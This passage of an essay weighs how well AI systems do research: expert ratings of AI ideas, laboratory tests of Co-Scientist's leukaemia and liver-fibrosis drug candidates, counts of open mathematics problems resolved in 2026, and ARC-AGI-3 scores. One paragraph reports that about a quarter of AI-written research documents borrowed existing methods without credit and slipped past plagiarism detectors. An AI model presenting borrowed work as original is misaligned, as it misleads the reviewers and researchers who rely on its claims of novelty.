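The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 before the projects were carried out and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards. The study shows that the first reviews overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better, because the final difference was not statistically significant. The team's explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess the experimental result, which reviewers of a finished project can see.

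Reviewers can also rate an idea as novel because they don't know where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing work's method step for step or borrowed significantly from one. None of these documents credited the source, and plagiarism detectors missed the borrowing.

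With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The experts may also have undercounted, since they could report only the sources they found. The instructions they were given may matter as much as the rate. Someone asked to score an idea from 1 to 10 has little reason to spend hours searching for an earlier version, so a high novelty score is a poor substitute for a search.

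These three studies used models that are now old. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and covers newer models, including reasoning models, though its design is different. The researchers took puzzles from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had models propose hypotheses, and invited the preprints' authors to rate them. The 6,749 scientists who took part gave 25,139 sets of ratings. They knew their puzzles unusually well, but they had also published their own answers, which may have made them less open to other answers.

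Older models without extended reasoning tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but the reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the human authors'. Every model still proposed far fewer null hypotheses than people did. A null hypothesis is that an expected effect is absent, for example that a new diet makes no difference to sleep. A system that nearly always predicts an effect will mislead a laboratory whenever there is none, even though it will look perceptive in other cases.

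The scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, regardless of how highly they rated it. A low adoption rate is therefore only weak evidence that the ideas are bad.

Bao and colleagues also found that widely used automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the experts. Language models acting as judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high scores and strongly favoured AI-written ones for novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related evidence that reviews written by models focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. A developer's claim that its system produces novel ideas therefore means little if another model scored them. The scientists' ratings are also limited because the scientists, like the researchers in the AInstein study, judged hypotheses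 as written.

### A leukaemia drug candidate

Proposals tested in a laboratory are better evidence. Specialised prediction systems such as AlphaFold have also led to confirmed discoveries, but they are a different kind of evidence. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and a researcher chooses the protein and interprets the result. A language model reads papers and proposes the hypothesis itself, though an agent may use a specialised system as a tool.

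The *Nature* paper on Co-Scientist reports tests of existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. In the first test, cancer specialists chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked candidates. Three inhibited leukaemia cells, but there was already some evidence for these candidates. An earlier trial of one of them, binimetinib, had found limited benefit when doctors gave it alone to patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, but the cell tests can't assess whether that would help.

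The second test is more relevant to novelty. Co-Scientist had to propose drugs that nobody had repurposed for this cancer and that had no preclinical evidence, meaning no earlier support from cells or animals. Experts selected three: nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6. The first two had little effect on the leukaemia cells tested. KIRA6 worked, though very unevenly. The usual measure is the IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' growth or survival, so a lower figure means a stronger effect:

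| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. KIRA6 did this well for KG-1a, which was 18 times as sensitive as the control. NOMO-1 was only slightly more sensitive than the control, and the other two leukaemia lines were less sensitive. The 18-fold figure is the best of four comparisons with the same control line.

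The idea was also only partly new. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already explored as a target in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6. Co-Scientist's output mentioned this earlier work and rated its hypothesis as moderately novel. This is about the third rung on the ladder of results, a new result by a standard method.

One success in three is hard to interpret without knowing how often other drugs would succeed. If 10% of plausible drugs would do as well in these cells (an invented figure), three drugs picked at random from them would include at least one success 27% of the time. Testing a random sample of plausible drugs in the same cells would estimate that rate.

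The system also proposed seven drug combinations as synergistic, meaning that the drugs would do more together than their separate effects predict. For example, if one drug leaves 50% of cells alive and another leaves 40%, the two together would leave 20% if they acted independently, and fewer if they were synergistic. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some were synergistic and others were antagonistic, meaning that the drugs worked against each other.

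*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that claims should be no stronger than the evidence. It suggests saying only that Co-Scientist "generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings", where "in vitro" means outside a living body. This wording rightly leaves out any claim about patients and reflects the experts' role in selecting what to test.

### Liver fibrosis and a human comparison

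Unlike the leukaemia tests, a test on liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis, included drugs chosen by a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs based on his own knowledge and reading, and neither showed any benefit in human liver cells. According to Google DeepMind, two of three drugs from Co-Scientist's proposals blocked fibrosis and also promoted regeneration of liver cells.

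Peltz's guidance also contributed to the system's success. He told PsyPost, in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that he had prepared the prompt carefully. It directed the system towards epigenomic effects (changes in how cells use their genes) and named the experimental method, which used small liver tissues grown in the laboratory. Google DeepMind says Co-Scientist picked the three drugs, but according to *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, experts selected them from 15 top-ranked proposals. If so, the result of two out of three reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's, and nobody knows how the other 12 proposals would have done.

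The sample is also too small to show that Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz. Two of the five drugs worked, both from Co-Scientist's list of three. If the two lists were equally good, this would happen by chance 30% of the time (3 of the 10 possible pairs). The result is more impressive compared with random picks if few plausible drugs work. If only 10% would work, three random picks would include at least two successes about 3% of the time.

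A convincing comparison would need far more drugs. Suppose two-thirds of the system's choices work and only one-third of an expert's do. A laboratory would have to test about 35 from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference. It should also fix both lists before testing, take the system's choices in the order the system gave them, and keep the people measuring the cells from knowing which list each drug came from.

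## Comparing what models and people can do

Single successes such as the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture are, in Epoch AI's phrase, "an existence proof" that AI can contribute a great deal to research mathematics. But they don't show how many such problems models can solve, or what people can still do that models can't. Answering those questions requires comparing people and models on the same tasks.

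### One list for both sides

The comparison should start from a list of problems that somebody fixes before either side begins. Each side gets a stated amount of time and money. The tester then counts the problems that both sides solved, that only people solved, that only models solved, and that neither solved. An average score hides most of this, as in these two invented lists of 100 problems:

| | Both | Only people | Only models | Neither | People's score | Models' score |
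|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 48 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 50% | 50% |
| List B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

On list A, people and models solve nearly the same problems, so a team using both solves 52. On list B, the team solves 90. If a later model solves 60 of the problems on list B, the extra ten may be ones that people could already solve, in which case the team still solves 90. They may also be the ten that neither people nor the earlier model could solve, in which case the team solves all 100.

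Most real lists of problems can't fill all four columns. People have already solved every problem on an ordinary benchmark, so the column for models alone is empty. On a list of open problems, people begin with a score of zero, so the comparison can only favour the models. A fairer list would contain questions that are new to both. First Proof's unpublished lemmas could work, if specialists who had never seen them also got 24 hours to solve them.

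In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň give a fixed list of problems from 35 areas of theoretical computer science, all of which were open problems on 1 January 2026. For each problem they give a precise statement, the sources, and a probability that a public solution now exists, with the date of the earliest one they found. A probability is more suitable than a yes or no because many recent proofs have yet to be read. But some of the listed problems now have public solutions, and if Koucký and Rozhoň chose the list late in the year, they may have known which problems AI had solved. This concern doesn't apply to older lists, such as Hilbert's and the Millennium problems, which METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) offers as a crude way to measure progress.

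The budget matters because both models and people solve more problems when they spend more. The mathematician Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet on whether AI would be writing papers fit for the *Annals of Mathematics* by early 2030. Litt told Epoch AI that they limited the cost to about $100,000 per paper, their estimate of what such a paper costs when a human mathematician writes it. By that measure, the Navier–Stokes run, which cost millions of dollars, should be compared with what mathematicians could do with the money for several dozen such papers.

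The comparison also depends on whether a model is measured against individuals or a group. Litt pointed out that the few leading models mostly solved the same benchmark problems, while each problem had been solved by at least one person. One model could therefore outscore every individual mathematician and still score below mathematicians as a group.

Even equal scores can reflect different skills. A person who gets stuck on a proof may have to guess an intermediate result and then prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has memorised the literature may be able to retrieve the result instead. Litt therefore thought that the same question tests reasoning in people and mostly knowledge in models. Epoch AI had some evidence for this from its FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems are rated for background knowledge, length of calculation and creativity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a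 Google model from 2025, did worse on problems that needed more background or more calculation, but its scores were unrelated to the creativity ratings.

### Counting the most-discussed open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count so far. It ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The earlier total was at most 31 in 34 years, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the old average.

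Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The analysis therefore doesn't support the idea, which Gowers thought possible in May, that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples.

The factor of 70 depends heavily on the list. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, made a similar count from Wikipedia's page of unsolved mathematics problems and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. That is about a fourfold increase. The 2026 count is probably too low, because Wikipedia's editors can hardly have kept up with the hundreds of results from October, and three of the 13 were not yet on the page. However, one of the 13 is a candidate theory in physics rather than a solution to a mathematical problem.

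The ranking by mentions may err in the other direction, by making the human record look worse. Papers usually stop discussing a problem as open once somebody solves it, so a ranking that adds up mentions over many years would favour the problems that people had failed to solve for longest.

How often a problem is mentioned is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Litt noted that many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis or P versus NP without making progress on either. Some questions are so specialized that perhaps ten people in the world can understand them, and these won't reach a top 100 however hard they are. But a frequently mentioned problem is unlikely to have stayed open just because nobody had time for it, which is the usual doubt about results from the Erdős list.

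ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance instead. Language models compare two problems at a time on criteria such as how central each is to its field and how much its solution would affect other fields. This method can identify important problems that few papers mention. But fame is still one of the criteria, and the judges are language models, like the solvers. Agreement between this ranking and one based on mentions would therefore be reassuring, but not independent confirmation.

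The larger uncertainty is how much people contributed. djbinder describes the recent solutions as coming either from AI systems or from people with heavy AI assistance, so the 32 can't all be credited to models alone. Alpöge and Claude, for example, solved the Riemann hypothesis together. But the contrast with the past would remain even if models had produced only a quarter of the 32 without substantial human help. That would still be eight in six months, twice as many as people solved in their best year.

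djbinder calls current models "superhuman" at finding solutions to open problems. As a description of speed and breadth, the word is justified, since no person or group has ever settled so many well-known questions so quickly. It would be wrong to read it as covering every open problem. The model behind the October release failed on about nine in ten of those it tried, and nobody has given a large group of specialists the same months and money to work on the same list without AI. By now it would be difficult to find such a group.

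### Litt's forecast of uneven ability

In early 2026 Litt, who teaches at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he expected models' abilities to stay uneven. He suggested thinking of a model as one more mathematician, very good at some problems and bad at others. Models were already better than he was at proving certain inequalities, where writing code and testing cases helps. He thought that in algebraic geometry they mostly searched the literature for the statement and added a step or two. He expected that even a model that wrote papers for the best journals would leave plenty for other mathematicians to do, as the strongest living mathematicians do now.

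Progress was soon faster than Litt had forecast. He gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved within ten years, and predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the Millennium problems in that time. By May he had praised the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. In September OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, though staff directed the search, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved.

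The contrast he drew between fields of mathematics has weakened as well. Leech and colleagues describe the October release as covering most broad areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that OpenAI's model used one of his favourite tricks on two problems in the release that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

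But a list of successes doesn't show whether models are equally good in every field. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress, sorted by subject. If 20% of attempts in combinatorics succeeded and 2% in algebraic geometry, Litt would still be right that the fields differ, even though models had improved in both.

An example from the summer illustrates his broader point that a model can be excellent at one kind of work and poor at another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about networks, but scored low on a set of simple puzzle games.

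### Learning an unfamiliar game

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 as the third in the series of tests that Chollet began. Each is small, two-dimensional and turn-based, and the player acts and sees what changes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The test is meant to measure how well a system learns from little experience, and it leaves out anything that would reward specialist knowledge.

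OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the model's difficulty with the benchmark to memory. The official harness didn't carry the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long record to fit the model's input. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

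In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while the other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the run at several reasoning settings, including these:

| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
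|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. The human baseline is 100%, meaning people can solve all the games. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, though users were still reporting failures in other work.

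The higher scores seem fairer for a comparison with people, although Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the result to the software around the model. The gap between the two columns is large, but as ARC Prize describes it, the second harness preserves the model's own earlier work and gives it no information about the games. A person playing a game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody would count that as outside help.

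The leading model has therefore closed the gap on games of this size, but systems that can run offline have not yet done so. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's competition, where every winning solution is open source, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. On the older ARC-AGI-2, which consists of non-interactive visual puzzles, the winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

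ARC-AGI-3 tests learning only on the small scale of a puzzle game, though. Litt's own example of unfamiliar material was a larger one, a new kind of space that the mathematician Peter Scholze is developing. A person can "make friends with" such an object over months by working out examples until they have a feel for how it behaves. Litt said a model could read Scholze's paper, but developers would have to train a new model for it to know the object in that way. This is less certain now that an agent can work on one subject for days and build on its own notes.

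### Posing fruitful questions

Solving problems faster leaves fewer good ones to solve. Tao argued in September that mathematicians have a limited stock of fruitful open problems and are now using it up. Anyone can come up with more questions, such as the value of some very distant digit of π, but the answer would teach nobody anything. He compared the situation to that of a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water.

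It is mostly unknown whether models can find questions worth working on. Computers can check proofs but not whether a question will lead anywhere, and the counts of solved problems start from questions that people asked. Bubeck told The Washington Post in mid-2026 that the models' weakness was understanding why anyone was working on a problem. A mathematician usually wants a result to serve a larger programme, he said, and "these models don't have broader agendas". He gave this opinion before the autumn's results, but he works for OpenAI and had little reason to play down its models.

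One could test this by collecting 100 questions from specialists and 100 from models in the same field, mixing them, and giving all 200 to the same solver. Other mathematicians, who don't know where the questions came from, would then judge which answers taught them something. Rating only the questions wouldn't be enough, since AI research ideas in language processing were rated above human ones but lost that lead when researchers carried them out. Such a test used to be impractical because answering 200 research questions could take decades. If models can answer even 20 of them within days, testers could learn something from those answers.

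### Definitions and theories

David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, thinks counting theorems misses the main product of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he quotes the geometer William Thurston's view that this product is "clarity and understanding", and supports it with a case from his own work.

Bessis considers one theorem in an unpublished paper to be his second-best result. Its proof takes a few pages and uses nothing advanced. The preliminaries are even easier, since they rewrite about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis later used one of those definitions as the key ingredient in solving a classical conjecture, which made his reputation. Other mathematicians also adopted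 the new language, and it appears in a 700-page book.

If we counted only resolved problems, Bessis would get credit for resolving the conjecture but not for the definitions, which he thinks were the better work. A model could likewise resolve a third of the most-discussed problems using concepts that people had supplied. Litt said he had not yet seen AI produce contributions like these: an interesting new definition, a conjecture about some new phenomenon, a theory, or a technique with no precursor in the literature.

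The example doesn't prove that models can't do such work, and it may suggest that they have begun to. If proving a hard theorem depends on finding the right definitions, then a system that proves very hard theorems must sometimes find them. Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need objects and theories that didn't exist yet. There is now a proof, so either it contains some of them or he was wrong. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains new techniques or new connections between branches of mathematics, but no person has read the whole proof. If specialists find a new concept in it, they will also have to ask whether it came from Claude or from Alpöge.

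So theory-building is better described as an unproven ability than as a known failure. The clearest evidence for it would be a definition that a model introduced unprompted and that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier. Litt suggests judging an idea by waiting five years and counting the new results that rest on it. That is a sensible test for human work, but at the pace of research in 2026, the effect might be visible much sooner.

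### Explaining a proof to people

A mathematician who proves a theorem normally understands it and can teach it to others, but AI can produce a proof without anyone gaining that understanding. Pagel writes that few people, if any, fully understand the hundreds of results OpenAI released this year. Aaronson (2026) implies in *The Mathocalypse* that this limits the results' value for now. He has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers, if and when they understood them.

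Models are already helping people understand shorter proofs. The best example is the October proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Within weeks, mathematicians had posted a series of simpler versions, and Quanta Magazine describes something like a competition to find the simplest. Kevin Barreto, the undergraduate who worked on the Erdős problems, shortened the proof to three pages with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Bryce Kerr, who produced another version, says he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck.

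Kerr's account is good evidence that a model can explain a new proof to an expert who asks the right questions. It is weaker evidence that a model can write an explanation that makes sense without those questions. Claude completely failed to write such an explanation of the Riemann proof in ordinary language, but that proof is exceptionally long, and people also struggle to explain long proofs. The two cases suggest that proofs are harder to explain when they are longer and contain more unfamiliar ideas.

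A tester could measure skill at explaining by giving one group of specialists a model's explanation and another group a human expert's, then setting both a new problem that requires the same idea. If the groups did equally well, models would have caught up with human experts at explaining. Litt adds that an explanation alone is never enough. He sees proving a theorem as a way to check that he has understood something, and says that even a model better than him in every respect "can't understand something for me".

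### Fields without a quick check

Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and laboratory science, because a computer can check a calculation but not whether the theory behind it describes the world.

A new case may show how far models can get under those conditions. Pagel reports that on 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have been looking for such a theory for about a century, because quantum theory and general relativity don't fit together. If this one holds up, it will be the strongest example yet of a model helping to build a theory. Other physicists can check fairly soon whether its mathematics is consistent. To find out whether it is true, someone will have to derive a prediction that differs from those of existing theories and find a way to observe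 it.
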